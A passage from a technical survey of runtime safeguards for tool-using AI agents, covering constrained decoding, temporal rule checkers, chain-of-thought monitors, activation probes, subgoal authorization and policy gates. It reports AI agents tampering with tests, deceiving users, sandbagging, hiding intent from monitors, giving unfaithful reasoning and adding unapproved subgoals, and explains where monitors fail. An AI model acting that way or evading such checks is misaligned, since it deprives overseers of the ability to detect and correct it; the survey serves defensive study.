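Both starts can lead to a valid output, so the mask doesn't change the first step, and the decoder picks A 90% of the time. The mask then forces the valid ending that the model would almost never have written. At the shop, A might be a refund request that the model starts before it has the amount. Without the mask, it would usually write "to be confirmed" in the amount field, which is invalid. The mask forces it to write a number instead. B might be a call that asks the customer for the missing receipt.

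*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a starker example with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 may only continue with 0, leaving 17 valid strings. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should produce 00000 one time in 17, but under masking it does so half the time.

Grammar-aligned decoding tries to correct this. It aims to sample from the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, where any two valid strings keep their original probability ratio, as *AdapTrack* (2025) states formally. To do this one token at a time, the decoder would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a valid output. For A and B, those products are 0.009 and 0.09. In a real model, that chance is a sum over an enormous number of continuations, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation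 generally impractical.

The simplest exact method is to let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and try again. In the example, only 9.9% of outputs are valid, so this takes about ten attempts on average. Lee and colleagues list several approximations that aim to do better. Adaptive sampling records the beginnings that led to invalid text and makes them less likely in later draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods start from a valid output and repeatedly propose changes, which they accept or reject so that the long-run frequencies of outputs approach the target distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend many partial outputs in parallel, drop the unpromising ones and duplicate the others.

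The extra drafts add a lot of computation for an agent that needs just one tool call at a time. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), grammar-aligned decoding also reaches the right distribution only asymptotically, so a few draws may not correct much. Two newer proposals try to avoid the extra computation. *The Parser Already Knows* offers a lightweight correction, and *GrammarRL* trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards it for good complete outputs.

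Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking never lowers the probability of the right answer, assuming that the right answer satisfies the constraint and that the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. The example is consistent with this. Masking raises A from 0.009 to 0.9 and B from 0.09 to 0.1, so if B is the right answer, its probability still rises slightly. But discarding invalid outputs and retrying would have raised B to 0.91. The proof shows that masking is at least as good as a single unconstrained attempt, but doesn't show that it is as good as retrying.

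For R5 alone, none of this matters, because every finished output is valid either way. It matters for which valid action the agent takes.

### Speed

Before each new token, the parser has to check the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, against the grammar. *XGrammar* (2024) does most of this work in advance. For most tokens, the result depends only on the current grammar rule, so the program can store it and check only the remaining tokens against the parser's full stack as the model writes. The paper reported speedups of up to 100 times over earlier systems.

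Preparing a grammar in advance is worthwhile only if many requests share it, and agents often have different tools from one request to the next. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 100 requests, each with tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse an earlier request's complete grammar, but with 100 tools per request, 79.9% of the grammar's parts had already appeared. XGrammar-2 therefore stores the parts and delays much of the preparation until the model's text reaches the part that needs it. It also lets the model write freely until a tag opens a tool call, then applies that tool's grammar until the call is complete.

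On a set of function-calling conversations, XGrammar-2 took about 10 milliseconds to prepare a grammar, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar. A competing engine, llguidance, added about 0.25 milliseconds per token in one tool-call format and more than 1 millisecond in another. In a complete serving system with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, latency with XGrammar-2 was within 6% of that of unconstrained generation. Larger models take longer to generate each token, so the relative slowdown is probably smaller for them.

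Li and colleagues ran these comparisons on their own system, and some of the competitors' problems may have come from the versions they combined. Outlines, a widely used library, could not handle changing tool sets in that serving system, and llguidance returned empty outputs with the smallest model. They also discuss WGRAMMAR, which reuses prepared parts within a template but not across similar grammars in general. Still, a delay of a few per cent is unlikely to stop a shop from enforcing R5.

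### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

A more serious worry is that models solve problems less well when they have to write in a fixed format. Several studies since 2024 have found lower accuracy with structured output, and many researchers blamed masking.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of masking from the effect of asking for a format. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without masking. Average accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when masking also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without masking. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost almost no accuracy when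 the prompt asked for a format.

One of those three, gpt-5.4-nano, lost 59 percentage points of accuracy in mathematics when masking enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders that the grammar accepted, such as a promise to solve the problem. This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

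Nguyen and colleagues are more favourable to masking. They tested ten open models on arithmetic, competition mathematics and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and format, masking matched or improved accuracy. In one setup, for example, the models reasoned freely and then gave a plain-text answer in a second pass. Masking that answer raised accuracy on the letter puzzle from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The mask also required exactly four letters, so part of the gain came from information about the answer's length.

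The two papers also score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it in the required format, whereas Lee and colleagues try to recover it by other means. Masking looks better under the stricter scoring. That scoring seems more appropriate for tool calls, because the payment service can't run a request it can't read. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where getting the format right is part of the task.

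Masking can also make a model's output worse if the grammar's symbols don't line up with the model's tokens. A model may normally write a quotation mark and a colon as a single token, but a decoder that permits only one symbol at a time forces it to write them as an unfamiliar pair of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can reduce accuracy significantly and proposed a decoder that intervenes as little as the grammar allows.

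*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that keeping to a schema can take up a material part of a model's capacity when the model has fewer than 3 billion parameters. In code generation, however, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* found that well-chosen constraints helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

The best-supported remedy is to let the model reason first and constrain only the final part. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, and fell significantly in two. Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that added fewer than 15. In that version, the model reasons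 in plain text and the decoder switches the grammar on at the token that would normally end the response. The shop's agent can work similarly if it writes its reasoning freely and the grammar applies only inside the tool call.

### Constraints that depend on earlier calls

A fixed grammar can't enforce R1 because R1 depends on earlier calls. The shop could rebuild the grammar before every model call and include `open_account` only for customers it has already verified. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system, Agent-C, which checks each proposed call against the trace before the call leaves the generation step.

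Policy authors write the rules for Agent-C in a small language with five basic forms.

| Form | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Before | Whenever the agent makes a certain call, it has made a matching call earlier |
| After | Whenever the agent makes a certain call, it makes a matching call later |
| Seq | The run contains one call followed by another |
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition |
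| Exists | At least one call to a tool meets a condition |

With tool names from the shop, R1 would look like this:

```
before(
  open_account(customer=c), True,
  f:verify_identity(customer=d),
  output(f) == "verified" && c == d
)
```

`True` means the rule applies to every attempt to open an account. The last line requires that the identity check succeeded and was for the same customer.

Conditions can also use facts from outside the trace, through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. One rule in the paper uses such a function to check whether a refund goes to the original payment method. The shop could enforce R2 with a function that returns the customer's refund total for the day. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes these records in the meantime, so two runs that refund the same customer at the same time could together exceed $200.

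To check a call, Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, with the new call added, into logical formulas. It then uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The call passes if at least one continuation of the run would satisfy all the rules. If the agent tries to open account 4417 as its first action, the call fails because no later action can put an identity check before it.

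With an open-weight model, the process works as follows.

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments one by one, under a grammar for tool calls. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes it and the model writes it again.
2. Once the arguments are complete, Agent-C fetches the outside facts that the rules need and runs the solver.
3. If the call passes, the harness executes it.
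4. If it fails, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name, and the model generates a new call with a penalty on repeating the violation. Here it might write `verify_identity` instead.
5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error message in the prompt, which the model reads at its next step.

Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has a variant without backtracking for closed models. The model writes a whole call, Agent-C checks it, and if the call fails, the model starts again from the full prompt. This is almost the same as a gate that retries. Even in the version with backtracking, the solver runs only after the arguments are complete, so the main advantage of backtracking over such a gate is that producing an alternative takes less computation.

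Agent-C can express R4 as an After rule but can't guarantee it, for the reason Ray gives about irreversible actions. If the agent tries to finish without confirming a refund, Agent-C can only end the run with an error, and its guarantee doesn't cover runs that end that way.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 simulated customer-service tasks in retail and 50 for an airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules, and success is the share in which it also completed the task. Only the Qwen models used backtracking.

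| Model | Setting | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Retail | 23.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 34.7% | 100% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
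| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The paper proves that Agent-C admits only calls that comply with its formal rules, so the 100% compliance rate mostly confirms that the software works as designed. The success rates are more informative, since strict rules could easily have stopped agents from finishing their tasks. The large gains for the Qwen models need careful interpretation because success can't exceed compliance. An unrestricted Qwen3-32B could not have scored above 37.7% in retail, however many tasks it finished. AgentSpec, which applies rules to calls after the model has written them, reached 38.7% success with this model on the airline tasks, slightly more than Agent-C, but its compliance was only 79.3%.

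For each setting, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as cancelling someone else's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden goal in five of the 17 retail tasks (29.4%). With Agent-C, no model did so in either setting.

Backtracking raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in retail from 36.5% to 42.1% and reduced the tokens it wrote per step from 600 to 359. Agent-C is still slower than the unrestricted agent. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 for the unrestricted agent.

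### Valid calls with wrong values

The guarantee depends on the rules being correct. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the policy text, and Qwen3-8B scored the same as with the handwritten rules, 100% compliance and 42.1% success in retail. But the generated rule for reading a customer's details, which the paper prints and calls correct, accepts any customer number after any successful lookup by email. The handwritten rule requires the customer number to match the one from the lookup. The experiment used only ordinary tasks, in which customers mostly ask about their own accounts, so it was unlikely to reveal the difference.

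Some rules also rely on what the model reports. The policy requires the customer's explicit approval before certain changes to an order. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, that records this approval in the trace, and the rule checks that the agent called it first. Because the model makes that call, it can record an approval that the customer never gave. A shop could prevent this by having its website write the record when the customer presses a button.

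*The Constraint Tax* describes the corresponding failure of masking as "wrong answer, valid schema". A grammar that accepts any text in the body of an email also accepts another customer's address there, which breaks R3. A refund request can have the right format, come after an identity check, stay under $200 and still name the wrong order. A check against the shop's records could catch that error if someone had written a rule for it. But if the customer lied about the kettle being broken, the records may contain nothing to check the claim against.

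## Checking the model's reasoning and plans before it acts

Checks on the format and order of tool calls miss some mistakes that are visible earlier, in how the agent decides to make a call. For example, the shop's agent might decide to refund a broken kettle without looking at the customer's photo of it. A check at this stage can examine four things.

| What the check reads | What it observes | An invariant for the shop | What it can do |
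|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The text the model writes before a call | No refund follows reasoning that reveals a skipped identity check | Hold the call, return an error or alert a person |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model as it processes each token | The score for "deceiving the customer" stays below a threshold | Stop the run, or change the numbers |
| Declared plan | A subgoal that the agent submits in a structured form | Every subgoal stays within the task the shop approved | Refuse to activate the subgoal |
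| Evidence so far | The files, records and results in the trace | No refund for damage before the agent has opened the photo | Postpone the call and list what is missing |

Written reasoning and activations come from the model itself, so checking them works only if they reflect what leads to the action. Software can compare a declared plan with an approved task regardless of how the model reasoned. The harness keeps the record of evidence, so the model can't add an observation just by writing that it made one.

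### Monitors that read the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually a second language model, reads this text. At the shop, the harness could send the monitor the agent's reasoning with the question "Does the agent intend to pay without verifying the customer?" The monitor would be a gate because the harness would hold the refund until it received the answer.

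OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that monitors that read a model's reasoning had caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. The monitor can be less capable than the model it reads. In *CoT Monitoring*, the accompanying paper, GPT-4o effectively monitored the stronger o3-mini. But monitoring can become less reliable if developers also use its results in training. When OpenAI penalised models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. Developers who train their own agents should therefore keep the monitor's verdicts out of the training reward.

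OpenAI now monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor reads the model's reasoning together with its tool calls and outputs, and the internal version pages people who can stop a workload. If the model issues a refund, the money may leave before anyone reads the page.

### Checking individual steps

A step verifier looks for mistakes in the reasoning, whereas a monitor like the one described above looks mainly for bad intentions. Suppose the agent writes, "The order is from May 2024 and the warranty lasts two years, so it covers a fault in August 2026." A verifier could take the dates from the order record, calculate that the warranty ended in May 2026, and report the error to the model so that it can rewrite the step before proposing a refund. A gate for R2 would not catch this error, because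 a $120 refund is within the daily limit.

The invariant is that each step the verifier can parse follows from the records and the earlier steps. Ordinary code can check dates and sums exactly. For other steps, developers can use a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as a way to guide an agent towards better actions, which is weaker than preventing bad ones. It also cites a warning from Vasudev and colleagues that intervening can rescue a failing run or disrupt one that would have succeeded. A verifier that rejects correct steps may therefore be worse than no verifier.

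### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest of an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both models, since the agent has to write down the relevant information and the monitor has to understand it. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds.

- **Intervention tests** add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
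- **Process tests** use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and ask whether the monitor can find the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that software can label. If an agent passes the tests in an impossible coding task, for example, it must have tampered with them, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

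The score is the share of violations that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless runs that it leaves alone. A monitor that misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues chose this score in *Monitoring Monitorability* because it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so they can compare models that misbehave at different rates.

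Anyone who runs a monitor also has to consider how often runs break a rule. Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 runs do, and the monitor correctly classifies 99% of the violations and 99% of the harmless runs. It scores an excellent 0.98 and catches 99 violations, but it also flags 999 harmless runs, so about nine in ten alerts are false.

Another difficulty with intervention tests is that observed outcomes don't usually show which cases an intervention caused (*Learning to Be Monitored*, 2026), so the score only approximates what the test is meant to measure. Suppose the agent pays a doubtful claim in 9 of 30 runs, and in 24 of 30 when the customer adds that a manager has already approved it. If these rates are accurate, the added sentence caused at least 15 of the 24 payments, but the results don't show which ones.

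Chance can also distort the score. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) corrected a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run, but by then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the test was counting ordinary mistakes as sandbagging. The corrected test uses 60% of the samples to select problems and the rest to calculate the score. With this change, too few valid problems remain late in the run to report a score.

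The main results from December 2025 were encouraging. In almost every setting, a monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and monitorability did not fall meaningfully over two large reinforcement learning runs. One exception was Scruples, a test that looks for reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low.

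Two of the findings are useful for building agents. A smaller model that reasons more can perform nearly as well as a larger model that reasons less, and it is easier to monitor, although it uses more computation. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, also helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. The model's reasoning about that question helped more than its answer did. OpenAI called the follow-up results preliminary.

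Other developers have started to use the published tests. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model matches GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap in the reasoning-only results comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which are more often empty or nearly empty and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap largely closed in three of the tests when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions.

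A monitor that read everything also did worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths, but one that read only actions and answers did better on Astra. In two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In other tests, OpenAI attributes the difference to the monitor's errors on Sol.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI measures this with harmless instructions, such as reasoning only in lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had earlier published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but that reassurance largely doesn't apply to Astra. Still, controllability is only a warning sign. *The First Few Tokens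 Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the type of instruction and the test.

Models can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI released Astra despite a decline in how well it could be monitored, because other tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. When a model misbehaves less but is harder to monitor, its operator has to rely more on the model behaving well. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

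A shop that buys access to a model may not receive its reasoning, because some providers offer only summaries. Even the summaries can be missing. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. If the shop's gate depends on this text, it needs a rule for calls that arrive without any, because treating an empty summary as harmless would let through calls when the monitor has nothing to read.

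### Probes, steering and capping

A check can read the model's activations instead of the text it writes. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the token if the sum exceeds a threshold *c*. In symbols, the condition is *w* · *h* > *c*, where *w* is the list of weights.

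To find the weights, a developer collects activations from runs with and without a given behaviour, such as deceiving a customer, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activation is *h* = (5, 0) and the weights are *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. If the threshold is 2, the probe flags the token, and the harness can hold the tool call.

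A developer can also change the activations while the model runs. Both common methods use a direction *v*, a list of weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, such as (0.6, 0.8).

- **Steering** adds a fixed amount of the direction to the activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. A negative *α* lowers the score of every token it is applied to.
- **Capping** acts only if the score exceeds the limit *c*. It then subtracts the excess, so that *h* becomes *h* − (*v* · *h* − *c*)*v*.

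In the example, the excess is 1, so capping changes (5, 0) to (4.4, −0.8), which scores exactly 2. Steering with *α* = −1 gives the same result here. But steering would also lower a harmless token's score from 0.5 to −0.5, while capping would leave it unchanged. Capping should therefore interfere less with ordinary work, although a developer has to measure how much either method reduces a particular model's abilities.

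Capping guarantees that the score stays within the limit at the layer where it acts, but not that the model will handle refunds correctly. The direction may capture only part of what leads to deception, and later layers can still use information from the rest of the activations. Capping also changes what the model is likely to do without checking the resulting call, so it can't replace a gate.

A probe takes little computation. For a layer with 4,096 activations, it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while running an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic takes more computation than a probe because it has to run its own model over the text. However, a probe needs access to the internals of the agent's model, which a shop that uses a commercial service doesn't have.

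The fact that a probe takes little compute is a weak reason to choose it without knowing its error rates. OpenAI mentions activation monitoring as an alternative it is investigating in its discussion of Astra's monitorability, but gives no error rates for it. A developer could measure them with the tests from Guan and colleagues, which also work for monitors that read activations. The example of the 100,000 runs applies to probes too, and the problem is worse if the probe scores every token, because a long run gives it thousands of chances to raise a false alarm.

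### Authorizing the agent's subgoals

An agent working on a long task divides it into subgoals and changes them as it goes. Suppose the shop asks its agent to settle one complaint about a kettle. The payment service returns an error, and while looking for the cause, the agent finds that the whole batch of kettles was faulty. It then adds a subgoal to refund everyone who bought a kettle from that batch. Each refund could satisfy R1 and R2, but nobody approved the new subgoal.

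In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) check an agent's subgoals before it can act on them. A person or a trusted service first approves a contract for the whole task. The contract specifies the permitted action sequences, forbidden states, resources the agent may use, obligations it must meet and the condition for finishing.

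1. The agent submits a subgoal in structured form, with every sequence of actions that could follow from it.
2. The checker tests whether all these sequences fit both the parent goal and the contract. It also checks that the subgoal uses no additional resources, drops no obligations and can't count as finished on easier terms than its parent allows.
3. The checker returns Allow, Deny, Indeterminate or Reauthorize. Only Allow activates the subgoal. Reauthorize means that a policy or a relevant fact has changed since the earlier approval.
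4. Before each action takes effect, a second check confirms that the approval is still current and that the action is exactly the one it covered.

The central condition in step 2 is *K*<sub>new</sub> ⊆ *K*<sub>parent</sub> ∩ *t*<sup>−1</sup>*L*. *K*<sub>new</sub> contains the sequences the new subgoal could produce, and *K*<sub>parent</sub> contains those its parent still allows. *L* contains the sequences the contract permits, *t* is what the agent has done so far, and *t*<sup>−1</sup>*L* is the set of permitted ways to continue. If the contract permits "verify, open, refund, confirm" and the agent has verified the customer and opened the account, then "refund, confirm" is still permitted. A subgoal that could lead to "refund, refund, confirm" fails the condition.

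The checker ignores the agent's explanations, so describing the batch refund as part of settling the complaint has no effect on the verdict. Zhu and Wang prove that the agent can't take the task outside the contract if every protected action passes through the check, the software's model of the world is accurate, and approvals and actions can't overlap in time. They leave it to others to turn a request in ordinary language into a contract, which may be the hardest part for a shop.

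They tested the system on 48 pairs of cases, each with one acceptable change of plan and one that drifted from the approved task.

| Check | Acceptable cases completed | Drifted cases that went through | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed actions | 48 | 44 | 33 |
| Check of the past and planned actions | 48 | 11 | 0 |
| Subgoal authorization | 48 | 0 | 0 |

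Most of the improvement over a list of allowed actions comes from checking the history and the plan. The additional checks stopped 11 more cases. Five of these involved extra resources, five relied on outdated approvals, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. A check of the final state detected 33 violations, but only after they had happened.

Zhu and Wang built the test cases themselves and gave the system a fixed series of operations, with no language model proposing the plans. The perfect scores show that the software implements its rules correctly, but not whether a live agent could write valid subgoals or how often it would get stuck.

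The check is fast for small tasks, with a median of 84 microseconds to approve a subgoal on an Apple M4 Max. Parallel work is harder to check because the checker has to cover every order in which the actions could happen. Two independent subgoals of six different actions each can interleave in 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 ways, but the software accepts at most 256 sequences per goal, so it would return Indeterminate. The agent would then have to do the work in a more restricted order.

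### Holding an action until the evidence is there

An action can fit the task and still come too early. For example, a coding agent may edit a function before looking at the other code that uses it. Xu and colleagues call this premature commitment. Their system, ECLoop, published in July 2026, holds back an edit or a final submission until the trace contains the observations that justify it.

1. A language model reads the description of the bug and the structure of the code, and proposes conditions such as "inspect the functions that call the one you edit".
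2. ECLoop links each condition to specific functions or files and drops any that it can't link. Some links have to wait until the agent proposes an edit.
3. As the agent works, ordinary code compares its commands and their results with the conditions. The agent can't satisfy a condition by writing that it has looked.
4. The agent sees a list of everything that is still missing. It can read files, search and run diagnostics freely.
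5. When it proposes an edit, ECLoop checks only the conditions that apply to that edit. If any are unmet, it postpones the edit and tells the agent which ones.
6. After three holds on the same target, ECLoop lets the action through and records what was missing.

Step 6 weakens the guarantee that no edit happens before its conditions are met. This is a safety property, and a gate could enforce it by holding the edit indefinitely. ECLoop allows some violations so that the agent doesn't get stuck. This seems reasonable for an edit that developers can undo, but the shop would probably prefer to refer the refund to an employee after the third hold.

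Xu and colleagues ran ECLoop on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, with two models and two harnesses.

| Harness and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
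| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

The agents used fewer tokens even though ECLoop added a model call to write the conditions, apparently because they spent less time on unsuccessful fixes. In contrast, having the model review and revise its own finished patch up to three times lowered the success rate by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax-M2.5.

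Xu and colleagues attribute the few tasks lost under mini-swe-agent to ECLoop's limit of three holds, after which it let through edits without enough support. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same agents had solved those tasks without any check. Either the holds led the agents away from a good solution, or the runs differed by chance.

With GPT-5-mini, the full system solved 68 of 100 tasks. In separate tests, removing its ability to hold actions reduced this to 58, removing the list of missing evidence reduced it to 63, and replacing the structured conditions with a prose summary reduced it to 58. These differences are rough because there were only 100 tasks, but they suggest that telling the agent what to look at works better when the system also makes it wait.

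The quality of the conditions depends on the model that writes them. In these experiments, the same model also fixed the bugs, so if it didn't realise that a test mattered, it might neither run the test nor require it. A shop would also need its own kinds of evidence, such as order records and photos, because ECLoop relies on the structure of code to turn general conditions into specific ones. For common complaints, an employee could write the conditions once.

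### Whether the reasoning drives the action

Monitoring a model's reasoning relies on the assumption that the text reflects what produces the model's actions. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it does. Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness, because the monitor only needs enough of the reasoning to predict the behaviour it is meant to detect. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

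*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes between a model's propensity to write out its reasoning and the necessity of doing so. The propensity can change with the next round of training. Necessity is more dependable because a model that can't do a task without writing out the steps has to produce text that a monitor can read.

Astra provides evidence for this. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that take the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and had it work on them covertly during programming tasks. A monitor that read everything detected the mathematics every time.

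But models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how difficult competition problems can be before models solve them only half the time with no written reasoning. It measured difficulty in minutes and found 30.9 for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Deciding to pay a $120 refund takes far less thought than a competition problem, so for most of what the shop's agent does, the monitor relies on the model's habit of writing down its reasons.

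Changes in model design may weaken that habit further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that looped Transformers have alarmed safety experts. These models pass their activations through the same layers several times, so they do more computation for each word they write. The experts worried less about Astra than about later models whose reasoning might become completely unreadable. OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's greater control over its chain of thought doesn't come from its architecture.

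The clearest case of misleading reasoning comes from the health questions. When OpenAI added a patient's opinion to the prompt, Astra's answers shifted across many runs, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion. Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some of the best evidence.

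The shop's agent could similarly pay angry customers more while citing only the damage in its reasoning. Like any unequal treatment, this would not be visible in a single run.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Both scores are useful for tracking how changes in training affect a model. But an invented justification can be easy to follow and complete, so the agent's explanation of a generous refund could score well on both. The paper presents the measures as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

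Activations are closer to a model's computation than its text is, but probes that read them have a similar problem. Guan and colleagues point out that any partial view of a model, including the activations at one layer, may be unfaithful. If most of the deceptive examples used to train a probe were also angry in tone, the probe may have learned to detect anger instead of deception.

Checks on plans and evidence depend less on this assumption. In Zhu and Wang's system, an agent that submits a false plan can still take only the actions the contract permits, as long as the contract is correct and nothing bypasses the check. ECLoop verifies that the agent has looked at something, but not that it understood what it saw. The shop's agent could open a photo of an intact kettle, satisfy the condition and still pay for a broken one.

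## Checking each tool call against a written policy

The shop's agent makes every refund through a tool call to the payment service, with a name and arguments. A policy gate checks the call against written rules before it runs. The gate doesn't need access to the model's reasoning, and if the rules are ordinary code, the same facts always produce the same decision.

### One refund through the gate

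Suppose customer 4417 has already received $180 in refunds today and now reports a broken lamp.

1. The model proposes `pay_refund(customer=4417, amount=50)`.
2. The harness, which policy documentation usually calls the host, pauses the call.
3. The host assembles the facts that the rules need. Here it finds the $180 in the payment records.
4. A policy engine, a program that evaluates rules, receives the call and the facts. It adds 50 to 180 and compares the sum with R2's limit of $200.
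5. The engine returns the verdict "block" and a reason.
6. The host applies the verdict. It doesn't contact the payment service, and it gives the model an error message instead of a result.

The engine returns a verdict on each call, and the host enforces it. Because the two are separate components, the shop can use one policy for several agents and change it without touching their code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also argues that checks become difficult to audit when developers scatter them across many tools. But the verdict may be wrong if the host supplies the wrong facts, and the engine can't stop the call if the host ignores the verdict.

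### The Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) introduced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open standard for what a host sends to a policy engine and what it gets back. The announcement lists five checkpoints in an agent's run, while Microsoft's documentation, *Agent Control Specification*, lists eight. ACS is still in public preview, so these details may change.

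| Interception point | When the host calls ACS | Possible use at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | Refuse to start without access to the payment records |
| `input` | Once the input is complete | Send a legal threat to an employee |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives a prompt | Remove card numbers |
| `post_model_call` | After the model responds | Reject a malformed request (R5) |
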